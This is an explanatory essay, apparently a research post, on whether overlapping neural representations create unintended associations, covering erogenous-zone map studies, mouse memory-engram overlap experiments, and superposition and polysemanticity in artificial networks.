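Oliver Turnbull and colleagues tested Ramachandran's theory in *Reports of intimate touch* (2013). In an online survey, 793 people rated how arousing touch could be on 41 parts of their bodies, from 0 to 10. Most lived in Britain or South Africa. Their average age was just over 24, according to Pacific Standard's *The Feet Are Not an Erogenous Zone*. If touch spreads between neighbours on the body map, feet should get high ratings, and people who rate one body part highly should also tend to rate its neighbours highly.

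Neither prediction held. The clitoris and the penis had average ratings of 9.17 and 9.00, while the feet ranked near the bottom. Three quarters of participants gave their feet a zero, according to a newspaper report archived by News Sniffer. Ratings for body parts that are neighbours on the map did not rise and fall together. A few body parts, including the shin, were rated even lower than the feet. The shin's low rating counts against any version of the theory in which the genitals' area borders the leg's.

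Neuroskeptic's *The Erogenous Zones of The Brain* explains a further argument from Turnbull and colleagues. Electrically stimulating the primary touch cortex, even in the area for the genitals, causes a neutral tingling. If activity in that area isn't erotic, activity spreading into it from the foot's area wouldn't be erotic either. This would be weak evidence by itself, because so few of Penfield's patients felt anything in the genitals, but other findings agree with it. The brushing in Luijten's experiment activated the area for the genitals, although the researchers had designed it to avoid arousal and none of the men had an erection. Cazala and colleagues cite four pooled analyses of brain responses to erotic pictures and films, all of which found activity in the secondary touch cortex but not in the primary one.

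Turnbull still thinks leakage may occur, but in a different map. In a statement from his employer, Bangor University, republished by Medical Xpress, he said Ramachandran "may have chosen the wrong brain area" and proposed the insula, a deeper region involved in emotion and in the feeling of slow, gentle touch. Nobody had tested this directly when Panagiotopoulou, Filippetti and colleagues reviewed the question in *Dissociable sources of erogeneity in social touch* (2018).

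Their own experiment tested whether arousal depends on how someone is touched as well as where. In 19 couples, one partner stroked the other's neck or forehead at 3 or 18 cm per second. A type of nerve fibre in hairy skin that sends signals to the insula responds more strongly to the slower speed. Slow strokes were more arousing than fast ones, and strokes on the neck were more arousing than those on the forehead. Slower stroking increased arousal by about the same amount in both places, so a special sensitivity to slow touch probably doesn't explain why the neck is more arousing, and the experiment doesn't establish what does.

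Whether touch is arousing also depends on the situation. In *Topography of Human Erogenous Zones* (2016), 704 people coloured in the parts of a body where touch would be arousing, and they coloured a larger area for sex with a partner than for masturbation. A fixed leak between two patches of cortex should not depend on who is doing the touching. Self-touch may weaken leaks in general, though, which could explain the difference. Ramachandran and Hirstein found that amputees who touch their own faces often feel nothing in the phantom limb.

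### Being touched and being attracted

Turnbull's survey asked about touch on one's own feet, but a foot fetish is usually about someone else's. A person could be indifferent to a foot massage and still be strongly attracted to a partner's feet. The survey is also poor at detecting rare cases, since a few people who find foot touch erotic would hardly change the average. It is good evidence against a leak that affects most people, but much weaker evidence against an occasional addressing error.

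In *The Erogenous Mirror* (2020), Maister, Fotopoulou and colleagues had 613 people rate the same 41 body parts four times, for being touched, touching a partner, being looked at and looking at a partner. The body parts fell into three groups, which the researchers called sexual, sensual and non-arousing, and the same grouping closely fitted all four sets of ratings. Most people's desires therefore seem to follow a similar pattern whether the body is their own or a partner's. This makes Turnbull's results somewhat more relevant to attraction, but people with a fetish are by definition unusual, and neither survey analysed them separately.

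A leak could explain the attraction directly only if seeing another person's foot activated the viewer's own foot area, the activity spread to the genital area, and the result felt erotic. The evidence from stimulation and brushing counts against the last step. Alternatively, leaks from touch may have come first, and the person later learned to respond to the sight of feet. In that case, people with foot fetishes should usually find touch on their own feet arousing too.

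### Learning, culture and looks

A foot fetish could also come from ordinary conditioning, in which something becomes exciting because it has repeatedly accompanied arousal. The physiotherapist David Butler, citing Turnbull's paper, notes that common fetishes involve items associated with feet more than feet themselves. This favours conditioning, because shoes have no area in the touch map. It doesn't rule out interference between neighbouring areas of the map, since an interest that began with feet could have spread to shoes.

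In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes*, Alexander accepts that conditioning can make lingerie erotic, but doubts that it can explain why something only loosely connected with sex would become more exciting than sex itself. His most relevant data are about spanking. Aella, who runs surveys about fetishes, found that people who remember being spanked as children tend to find it more erotic. Alexander thinks the childhood experience is the most likely cause, but he also considers whether parents who enjoy spanking may both spank more and pass on the interest genetically. If childhood spanking caused the fetish, we would expect people with it to be older on average, because spanking used to be more common, but they are not. He notes that fetishes in general were less common then, which could hide the effect.

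One of his readers described something similar with feet. The reader spent weeks trying to make an image generator draw whole bodies without cutting off the feet, and began to feel delighted whenever feet appeared. The excitement faded when a newer version drew them easily. The reader called this "a bit of a foot fetish", though it sounds more like pleasure at succeeding than sexual desire. Still, it is an example of feet becoming rewarding to look at without any touch.

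Cultural meaning is another possible explanation. Turnbull and colleagues argue that culture and personal experience have little influence on erogenous zones, because average ratings were almost the same across nationalities, races and sexual orientations. This is reasonable evidence about culture, at least among young people in two countries and for touch on one's own body. It is much weaker evidence about personal experience, because if one person has learned to like feet and another necks, those differences largely disappear in a group's average.

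Or people may simply like how feet look. Freud's theory and Alexander's idea about latex are explanations of this kind, but neither comes with evidence.

Brain scans could help decide between these explanations. If adjacency matters, people with a foot fetish should have more overlap between their foot and genital areas than other people do, and Luijten's method could measure it. Such a difference would not show whether the overlap or the fetish came first, because years of experiencing feet and sexual arousal together might have increased the overlap.

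## Do neurons shared by two experiences link them?

In mice, researchers can alter which neurons two memories share and test whether the overlap changes behaviour, which is the last step in the proposed explanation. They can't run a comparable test in people, because it would require moving the brain's foot area away from its genital area to see whether the person's desires change.

A memory's engram is the set of neurons that store it. These neurons were active during the event, and the animal needs them to recall it. Two engrams can share cells even if most of their cells are far apart, so "overlap" here refers to patterns of activity rather than position on a map.

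### How neurons join a memory

Only some of the neurons in a brain region join any one engram. According to *The role of neuronal excitability, allocation to an engram and memory linking* (Lau, Rashid and colleagues, 2020), the neurons most likely to join are the most excitable ones, meaning those readiest to fire, when the event happens. Neuroscientists call this process memory allocation and describe it as a competition, because the cells that join also temporarily suppress their neighbours through inhibitory cells.

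Excitability alone can decide the outcome. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram*, a review, describes experiments on silent cells in the hippocampus, a region that represents places. Researchers excited a silent cell whenever the animal reached a certain spot, and the cell began to fire for that spot. Synapses, the connections between neurons, also matter. In *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2021) directed a fear memory to chosen cells by making learning strengthen the synapses onto them.

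In the lateral amygdala, where mice learn to fear particular sights and sounds, engram cells stay more excitable than their neighbours for about six hours after an event. A similar event within that time tends to activate many of the same cells. By the next day they are less excitable than their neighbours, so a new event activates different cells. Timing can therefore make two engrams overlap even if the events have nothing else in common.

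### Two boxes, five hours apart

Cai, Aharoni and colleagues (2016), in *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time*, had mice explore three boxes that differed in shape, smell and walls. The mice explored the first box a week before the third, and the second box five hours before the third. A miniature microscope on the head recorded neurons in CA1, part of the hippocampus. In eight mice, the neurons active in the third box overlapped more with those active in the second than with those active in the first. A different way of labelling active cells gave the same result, and the overlap between boxes explored a week apart was no higher than chance.

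Other mice explored the boxes on the same schedule and, two days after the last visit, received a shock in the last box. The researchers then measured freezing, a sign of fear. Mice froze as much in the box they had explored five hours before the last one, where they had never been shocked, as in the last box itself. They froze less in the box they had explored a week before. Each group had 15 to 18 mice.

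This is close to the kind of unintended association in question, because learning about one box changed the response to another, and the schedule had produced the overlap before the shock. But the two memories did not merge. Five days of harmless visits to the shock box reduced the mice's fear of it, while the same number of visits to the five-hour box did not.

The experiment on young mice doesn't show what caused the fear to spread, because the mice may simply have remembered the box they had explored a week earlier less well. Cai and colleagues got closer to a causal test with mice aged 14 to 18 months, whose CA1 cells are less excitable. In these mice, boxes explored five hours apart shared no more cells than boxes explored a week apart, and fear did not spread. They then used a virus to make a scattered set of CA1 cells respond to a drug. Twelve mice received the drug before both visits,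 so that the same cells would be excitable each time, and 21 received it only before the second. The mice that received it before both visits froze more than the others in the box where they had not been shocked.

That supports a causal role for overlap, but greater excitability can also strengthen a memory directly. A stricter test would be to silence the shared cells and see whether the link disappears.

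Something similar may happen in people. In *Human Memories Can Be Linked by Temporal Proximity*, people learned two sets of pictures three hours apart, and fear of one set spread to the other. The experiment tested memory and fear, but not whether the two sets shared neurons.

### A tone that nobody paired with a shock

In *Competition between engrams influences fear memory formation and recall* (2016), Rashid and colleagues gave mice a shock with one tone and later a shock with another. The Scientist reported that the same amygdala cells were active for both memories when the events were 1.5 to 6 hours apart, but not when they were 18 to 24 hours apart. When the researchers played the later tone without shocks until the mice stopped fearing it, the mice also became less afraid of the earlier tone, but only if the two events had been within six hours of each other. Unlearning did not spread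 this way in Cai's mice, possibly because they had been shocked in only one box, whereas Rashid's had been shocked with both tones.

Rashid and colleagues also made the cells sensitive to light so they could control them directly. They excited the same cells before each of two events 24 hours apart. Events that far apart would normally activate different cells. Silencing the shared cells later impaired both memories. Experimenters can therefore make two memories depend on the same neurons, though this test alone doesn't show that recalling one memory then triggers recall of the other.

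"Linking two memories was very easy," said Sheena Josselyn, one of the researchers, but separating memories that were normally linked was not. To separate the memories of two events close in time, the researchers silenced the earlier memory's cells before the later event, hoping that other cells would store it. Instead, the mice remembered the later event poorly. This fits the idea that the cells of a recent memory inhibit their neighbours, leaving few other cells available to store a new one.

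Both of Rashid's tones came with a shock, so the mice had good reason to fear each of them. Lau and colleagues, who included Rashid and Josselyn, paired only one tone with a shock. Either 3 or 24 hours later, they played a higher, pulsing tone without a shock. In later tests, the 3-hour group froze more at the harmless tone than the 24-hour group, which froze no more than mice hearing it for the first time. Both groups were equally afraid of the tone that had come with the shock.

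Lingering distress is an unlikely explanation, because the two groups had frozen about equally when they first heard the harmless tone. The mice also weren't simply confusing two similar sounds, because the effect appeared even when a light signalled the shock.

To test what caused the false fear, Lau and colleagues altered a random 10 to 15 per cent of the amygdala's main neurons so that one colour of light excited them and another silenced them. Exciting these cells just before the shock steered the fear memory into them. Silencing them during the harmless tone three hours later weakened the false fear, and exciting them during a harmless tone 24 hours later created it. The false fear therefore depended on whether the fear memory's cells were active when the mice heard the harmless tone. This is stronger causal evidence than Cai's, and the mice had no reason to fear the harmless tone except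 that it came soon after a shock.

How close in time two experiences must be to become linked seems to vary. In *Thalamic input to the lateral amygdala determines the temporal window* (2025), mice linked a neutral sound with a frightening one when the two were 30 minutes apart, but not when they were 60 minutes apart. Stimulating the amygdala's input from the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals, created a link at 60 minutes but weakened the link at 30 minutes, making the mice better at telling the sounds apart.

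### Silencing the shared cells

Yokose, Okubo-Suzuki and colleagues (2017) ran the most direct test in *Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories*. They taught mice to avoid a saccharin solution by letting them drink it and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Separately, they taught the mice to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. Then, in three sessions, they played the tone whenever a mouse licked the saccharin. Control mice got the saccharin without the tone.

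Afterwards, mice from the joint sessions froze when they tasted saccharin, as though they had heard the tone. In these mice, 15.2 per cent of the amygdala cells that were active during recall of either memory were active for both, compared with 9.1 per cent in the control mice and 8.2 per cent in mice that had no sessions at all.

In one experiment, the researchers silenced the tone memory's cells during the joint sessions, which reduced both the later overlap and the freezing at the taste of saccharin. In another, they let the link form and then made only the shared cells sensitive to light. When they used light to silence those cells, the mice froze less at the taste of saccharin but still avoided drinking it. Other mice, tested with the tone, were as afraid of it as before. When the researchers turned the light off, saccharin made the mice freeze again.

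This is good evidence for the fourth link of the chain, because the shared cells carried the association but were not necessary for either original memory. It is much weaker evidence that accidental overlap starts an association, because the researchers deliberately brought the two memories together and the extra overlap appeared afterwards. The control mice also had a modest overlap, without much effect on their behaviour.

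Mice that received the saccharin and the tone 30 minutes apart froze as much as those that received them together, so the two did not have to coincide. But the link did not form in mice that had never learned to avoid saccharin. Perhaps it helped that both memories were unpleasant, in which case the memories were not wholly unrelated.

### Same cells, different connections

Sharing cells does not always make memories depend on each other. In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams* (2018), researchers erased one of two linked fear memories stored in the same cells, each tied to a different tone, and the other survived. The memories stayed distinct because each tone reached the shared cells through its own synapses. Polysemantic neurons in an artificial network likewise need not cause confusion.

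Counting shared cells is therefore a rather coarse measure of overlap. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (2025) examines dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input. Boxes explored five hours apart again activated more of the same neurons than boxes explored a week apart, this time in the retrosplenial cortex. They also tended to activate the same stretches of dendrite, and reactivating the dendrites that had been active in one box was enough to link that box with another.

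The brain region may also matter. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which artificially reactivating a memory's cells induced false memories when the cells were in the dentate gyrus, one part of the hippocampus, but not when they were in CA1.

Memories can also become linked after both have formed, so overlap at the time of the events is evidently not the only route to an association. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* (2024) describes mice linking experiences that were days apart, when the cells of both memories became active together after learning.

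### Fingers glued together

Binding two fingers together, unlike amputation, leaves their input intact and makes them feel and move as one. *Perceptually relevant remapping of human somatotopy in 24 hours* (Kolasinski, Makin and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which researchers joined two neighbouring fingers of a monkey for months. Cells in the cortex came to respond to patches of skin that overlapped across the two fingers.

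Kolasinski and colleagues tried a brief version in people. They glued the right index and middle fingers of nine volunteers together for 24 hours, then mapped the fingers' areas in a powerful brain scanner and compared the maps with two made after normal use of the hand. They expected the glued fingers' areas to overlap more, but detected no change in them. The ring finger's area shifted, overlapping less with the middle finger's and more with the little finger's.

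Perception changed in the same pattern. Another nine volunteers, also with glued fingers, felt two quick vibrations on neighbouring fingers and judged which came first. Their judgements improved for the middle and ring fingers, worsened for the ring and little fingers, and did not change for the glued pair. They also mixed up the ring and little fingers more often when they had to press buttons quickly.

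The most likely explanation is that people used their hands differently. Gluing the middle finger to the index finger separated the middle finger from the ring finger, which may then have worked more with the little finger. Kolasinski and colleagues offer this as a possibility. If it is right, the overlap grew between fingers that people chose to use together rather than between the two that were glued.

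Confusion increased with overlap, as expected from interference. But the maps and the perception tests came from different people, and new habits could have changed both independently. The experiment also doesn't contradict the monkey results, because it lasted only a day and the monkey experiments lasted several months.

### When overlap drives memories apart

The rule that neurons which fire together strengthen their connections suggests that overlap between two memories should grow. Recalling one memory would partly activate the other, strengthen their shared connections and make them even more alike. Neuroscientists call this integration. *Inducing Representational Change in the Hippocampus Through Real-Time Neurofeedback* (2023) cites an example in people. After volunteers watched a stream of abstract images in which one particular image always followed another, the two images produced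 more similar activity in the hippocampus.

Other experiments have found the opposite, differentiation, in which the patterns for two memories become less alike. In 2019 the neuroscientists Victoria Ritvo, Nicholas Turk-Browne and Kenneth Norman proposed a rule that could produce both outcomes. Under this rule, low activity leaves synapses unchanged, moderate activity weakens them and high activity strengthens them. *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories* (2024) develops the rule into a simulation.

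Suppose one memory uses neurons 1 to 4 and another uses neurons 4 to 7. Recalling the first activates neuron 4, which passes some activity on to neurons 5, 6 and 7. If these barely respond, their connections with neuron 4 don't change. If they respond moderately, the connections weaken, and the second memory may stop using neuron 4, which would remove the overlap. If they respond strongly, the connections strengthen and the two memories become more closely linked.

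A rule with this shape can explain almost any result after the fact, because researchers can always say that activity was moderate when memories became more distinct and high when they became more similar. A proper test has to vary the activity in advance. *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus* (2022) did this indirectly by showing people pairs of images that ranged from very different to very similar. Only moderately similar pairs came to produce more distinct activity in the dentate gyrus, as the proposal predicts.

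Even so, the explanation may be different. *Correcting the hebbian mistake* presents a model of the hippocampus that learns from its prediction errors. The model's synapses also weaken at moderate levels of activity, so the two accounts share many predictions and are hard to tell apart.

On either account, the amount of overlap between two memories does not by itself predict whether learning will link them. Measuring the overlap only after learning can also mislead, because memories that interfered with each other may end up sharing fewer neurons than they did at the start.

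## Why do artificial networks make unrelated features share space?

In the mouse experiments, two memories shared neurons because of their timing or because an experimenter had intervened. In an artificial network, features come to share space through training, which repeatedly adjusts the network's connection strengths to reduce its loss, a score for how wrong its outputs are. If a layer has fewer dimensions than there are useful features, the network must either leave some features out or let the directions that represent them overlap. Training tends towards whichever option gives the lower loss.

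### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in 2022 with networks small enough to draw. The input x is a list of numbers, one for each feature, and most of them are zero. The network compresses the list into a layer with fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column W_i of the table W is one feature's direction, so Wx is the layer's state. Multiplying this state by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature's direction. The bias b adds a constant to each dot product, and the ReLU turns negative results into zero.

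The researchers varied the sparsity and importance of the features. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is absent from an input. Importance, I_i, is the weight of a feature's squared error in the loss, which is the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)² over all features.

One network had to represent five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles to each other and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

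Without the ReLU, a network gains nothing by making features overlap. The loss penalizes each feature left out and each overlap, with the overlap penalty growing as the square of the dot product, so the best network keeps only the most important features. The ReLU makes some overlaps harmless by removing negative errors, as it did for the three arrows at 120 degrees. Two opposite arrows work in the same way and fail only when both features are present and the arrows cancel.

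Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Suppose that each is present at strength 1 with probability p, independently of the other. A network that stores one feature perfectly and always reads the other as absent has an average squared error of p. A network that stores them as opposites gets both wrong, but only when they appear together, so its error is 2p². For features present 1 per cent of the time, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. (A network that guessed the average for the missing feature would do slightly better than one that guessed zero, which lowers the threshold but still leaves sharing far ahead for rare features.)

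### How much space each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated dimensions as a limited resource that features compete for. Their general formula for capacity, which also works when the arrows differ in length, is:

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The denominator is the same sum of squared overlaps as for arrows of length one, and the numerator adjusts for the length of the feature's own arrow. A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1, and an ignored feature has a capacity of 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once the space is full, giving one feature more capacity leaves less for the others.

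In the pentagon, five unit arrows are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Each has a cosine of 0.309 with the two arrows beside it and −0.809 with the two further away. Including the arrow's cosine of 1 with itself, the squares add up to 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5. Each feature therefore has a capacity of 1 / 2.5, or 0.4, and the five together use up the plane's two dimensions. Opposite pairs would give four features 0.5 each and leave the fifth with nothing. No other arrangement of five unit arrows in a plane has a smaller total of squared overlaps. When one feature is present alone, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a negative bias can reduce the two positive ones, which would otherwise be false responses.

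Scherlis and colleagues explain which features get space by asking how much the loss would fall if a feature had slightly more capacity. If it would fall more for one feature than for another, moving capacity from the second to the first lowers the total loss. In the best allocation, slightly more capacity would therefore reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares space. Some features are so important that more capacity would still be useful after they fill a whole dimension, so each keeps a dimension to itself. Others get no capacity because even a small share would reduce the loss more if it went elsewhere.

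This rule produces sharing only if each extra bit of capacity given to a feature helps less than the one before. Otherwise, the best allocation gives each feature full capacity or none. Scherlis and colleagues analysed when sharing occurs in a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the feature's importance. If the directions of two features overlap, the output also contains a term proportional to the product of the features, as though they were related. Scherlis and colleagues call these terms "hallucinated correlations".

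How much of this error is worth accepting depends on the features' kurtosis, which is high for quantities that are usually near zero and occasionally large. A feature that is +1 or −1 half the time and otherwise zero has a kurtosis of 2. If it is nonzero only one time in twenty, its kurtosis is 20. When kurtosis is below 3, the best network never makes features share space. At 20, features share space if their importance is between about a tenth of a cut-off and the cut-off itself. The cut-off depends on how much space there is. More important features get a full dimension each, and less important ones are dropped.

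A feature's capacity doesn't identify its neighbours. A capacity of 0.5 could mean that one other feature points in exactly the opposite direction, or that a hundred others each have a cosine of 0.1 with it. This difference matters when the concern is a link between two particular features.

### From polygons to large layers

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes they found were partly specific to the toy model. They also had to train each two-dimensional network several times and keep the best result, because training often got stuck in a worse arrangement.

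Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them present at a time. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one well represented and the other hardly at all, although all the features were statistically identical. As the layer widened, the share of features represented rose smoothly, reaching 100 per cent at a critical width. This width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present at once. The smooth rise differs from the 2022 calculations for very small networks, in which the best arrangement switched abruptly.

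Some results from 2022 held up. Even the narrow layers represented more features than they had dimensions, and more frequent features took up more space, just as a more frequent feature in the pentagon pushes the others away.

But the geometry looks different at this scale. Guo and colleagues predicted their results well by treating the directions of the represented features as approximately random, with overlaps spread as thinly as possible. Their formula gives a typical cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative, for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Each feature then has thousands of very weak neighbours instead of two or four strong ones. Competition for space alone would rarely produce a cosine of 0.8 in such a layer.

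*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale. When 160 features, each absent 99 per cent of the time, shared 20 dimensions, each feature had a capacity of only about 0.08. By that measure alone, the network looked as if it had dropped them.

Features also appear to share space in real language models, though the evidence is less direct because nobody knows the full list of features in these models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect over 100 features from small sets of neurons in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found neurons that responded to many unrelated phrases. The models represented the compound "social security", for example, through a combination of such neurons. The middle layers had neurons that seemed to respond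 to a single broad feature, such as whether a text was Python code, although Gurnee and colleagues say their method couldn't determine whether these neurons responded to anything else.

### Features that seldom meet

Competition explains why features share space, but not which ones end up together. There are 12 different ways to place five features around a pentagon. If the features are equally important, equally frequent and independent, all 12 give the same loss, so which one the network learns depends only on the random start of training.

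Which features overlap matters once some appear together more often than others. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, in which the members of a set always appeared together. The directions within each set were nearly at right angles, so the overlaps fell mainly between the sets. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions. In both cases, the overlap fell mainly between features that were less likely to appear together, where it would do the least harm.

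*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much an overlap between two features matters. Its "effective interference" score multiplies the cosine between the features' directions by how often both features are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. If all strengths are 1, two features with a cosine of 0.8 that appear together in one input in 10,000 score 0.00008, while two features with a cosine of 0.1 that appear together in one input in ten score 0.01, which is 125 times as much. Two features that never appear together score zero, however large their overlap.

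Their experiments with sparse autoencoders on a small language model fit this idea. The most restricted designs reduced overlap specifically among features that were active at the same time. But some of this pattern comes from the autoencoder's design.

A low score also doesn't rule out later problems, because it applies only to the data used to measure it. If two topics that rarely appeared together in training begin to appear together, a previously harmless overlap between their features starts to cause interference.

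### Sharing by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) explain how random starting values can make two features share a neuron even when the network has enough neurons to represent them separately. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

By chance, some neuron will respond slightly more to dogs than the others, and training strengthens that advantage. If the loss also penalises activity spread over many neurons, the dog feature ends up on one neuron, usually the one that was ahead at the start. The same neuron may also have been ahead for aeroplanes. If both features push its activity in the same direction, they interfere and the weaker one moves elsewhere, but both can stay if they push in opposite directions, because the ReLU filters out the interference.

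With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. The chance that both members of a pair start out strongest on the same neuron is 1/m, and half of these pairs have opposite signs, so the expected number of neurons shared by accident is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. Trained networks followed this trend closely.

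*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* seems to contradict this. In its version of the original toy model, networks with as many dimensions as features showed no superposition at any of seven levels of sparsity. Differences between the two experiments could explain this. The original toy model has no penalty on spread-out activity, so nothing ties a feature to a single neuron. Its features also sometimes appear together, which increases the error from representing two features in opposite directions, whereas the networks with accidental sharing were given one feature at a time.

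It is therefore uncertain how often these accidents happen in large language models. Most pairs of unrelated features seldom appear together, which should let accidental pairs persist, but ordinary language models don't usually have the penalty used in these small networks. Lecomte and colleagues show that random noise in the neurons can have a similar effect, so the penalty isn't the only possible cause.

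### Overlap that helps

Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that features which always appear together end up side by side if the network has no room to put them at right angles. They examined only simple pairs and sets of features. Prieto and colleagues studied a much richer pattern of correlations, using the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia text after leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Their networks placed "December" near "Christmas".

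In the clearest case, the network could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" when given it alone, but in real passages it explained more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles". Words such as the musicians' surnames raised the signal for "Beatles", and a negative bias and the ReLU usually kept this from causing a false response when the word was missing.

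This is a sensible way to save space when words are too rare to justify a dimension each. But the network is partly inferring "Beatles" from the words that usually appear with it. Prieto and colleagues note that the benefit depends on new text having the same correlations as the training text. In a passage where those correlations don't hold, the same overlap could mislead the network.

Whether related features become neighbours depends on how many dimensions are available. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

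Weight decay, a common penalty on large connection strengths, also favours helpful overlap. Storing 10,000 words as separately readable arrows of length one takes a total squared length of about 10,000. If the words' correlations let the network rebuild them from 1,000 shared dimensions, a total of about 1,000 is enough. In the experiments, clusters of related words were clear in a layer of 200 dimensions and weaker in one of 800, but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

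Features can also be neighbours because the task requires it. In another experiment, a network learned to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together especially often, but the network still arranged them by their coordinates. Keeping only the directions in its representations that encoded the coordinates reduced its accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 22 per cent. Cities had neighbouring representations in this network because of their positions on the map rather than a shortage of space.

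*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar case in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The features represented 4,516 intersections on a map, and their directions had an average cosine of 0.073, compared with 0.020 for random directions. For 61 per cent of the features, the nearest neighbour represented an intersection with the same set of legal moves. The significance of that figure depends on how common each set of moves was, but the clusters also matched legal moves better than they matched location. This grouping would help a network that has to predict the next move.

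### Telling chance from meaning

The same arrangement of features can arise for different reasons, so its shape alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Ivanov and colleagues imagine a network that represents rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails as arrows pointing in opposite directions, perpendicular to that plane. The triangle in this example reflects the rules of the game. In the toy model, three unrelated features form the same triangle because it packs them efficiently.

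The kind of unintended association to expect depends on whether features overlap by chance or because of the training data. If they overlap by chance, their meanings would not help predict which ones interfere with each other, and a second copy of the network, trained from a different random start, could have different neighbours. If the overlap reflects the data, both copies should have the same neighbours, and someone who knew the data well could predict many of them.

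Features that rarely occur together, such as those for marine biology and abstract algebra, can share space with little interference. The data determine which pairs these are, but a large model has an enormous number of them, and little in the data favours one over another, so which pairs overlap may depend partly on initialisation. Finding the same overlap in several networks is evidence that it isn't an accident of initialisation, but it doesn't prove that the features are related in meaning. They might share space because they reliably occur apart.

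### Same word, different meaning

Some unrelated concepts appear to share space because they have the same name. A neuron that responds to both a lender and the side of a river may be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how much this matters in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

Researchers measured how similarly neurons in nine models responded to pairs of sentences, using 407 ambiguous words. The pairs varied in whether they shared the same target word and whether the target words had the same meaning. If neurons mainly represent concepts, two words with one meaning should produce more similar activity than one word with two meanings. The opposite was true in all nine models. In the largest, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with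 the same meaning.

Sparse autoencoders did not fully separate the senses of ambiguous words. In two smaller models, 18 to 36 per cent of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses. An autoencoder with four times as many features gave nearly the same result, so the mixing isn't simply due to the autoencoder having too few features.

The size of the distortion depends on how it is measured. When a neuron flagged as polysemantic responded to two inputs, the inputs shared a word in about 57 per cent of cases. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that this figure does not apply to ordinary text, because all the test words were ambiguous. Their correction removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, a small early language model. They call this a conservative lower bound.

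One of their examples is less convincing. A feature in an autoencoder for GPT-2 did not distinguish the senses of 232 words, and they take this as a sign that it represents the form of words. But the feature was active on 47.5 per cent of inputs, so it can hardly be identifying any particular word.

A neuron that responds to the spelling "bank" is useful because the model has to recognise a word before it can work out the meaning. Learning about one kind of bank might well affect the other through this shared neuron, but the overlap isn't evidence that the model packed two unrelated concepts together for lack of space. Overlap from spelling is easiest to confuse with that kind of packing in the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues also found the most mixed neurons. In GPT-2, the extra similarity due to spelling made up 74 per cent of the full range between matched and unrelated sentences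 in the first layer, but 29 per cent in the last.

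## When does one feature set off another that is absent?

Two features can overlap without either ever falsely activating the other, because networks learn to remove much of the error that overlap creates. Spurious co-activation therefore depends on the input as well as the overlap. The pentagon from the toy model is small enough to check this by hand.

### What the filter removes

When one feature in the pentagon is present at strength 1, a bias of −0.309 cancels the readings of 0.309 for the two features beside it, and the ReLU removes the negative readings for the other two, so no absent feature gets a response. The bias also lowers the reading of the present feature from 1 to 0.691. Longer arrows can make up for this, but the network will still miss a feature that is only weakly present, for example at strength 0.3.

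Number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon. With that bias and arrows of length one, the detectors give these readings:

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 1 and 2 cause no error when both are present, because each adds 0.309 to the other, which exactly cancels the bias. But when features 1 and 3 are present, each adds 0.309 to feature 2, which lies between them, and 0.309 is left after the bias. Features 1 and 3 also weaken each other, because their arrows have a cosine of −0.809. Each gets 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which the bias pushes below zero, so the only response is to feature 2, which is absent.

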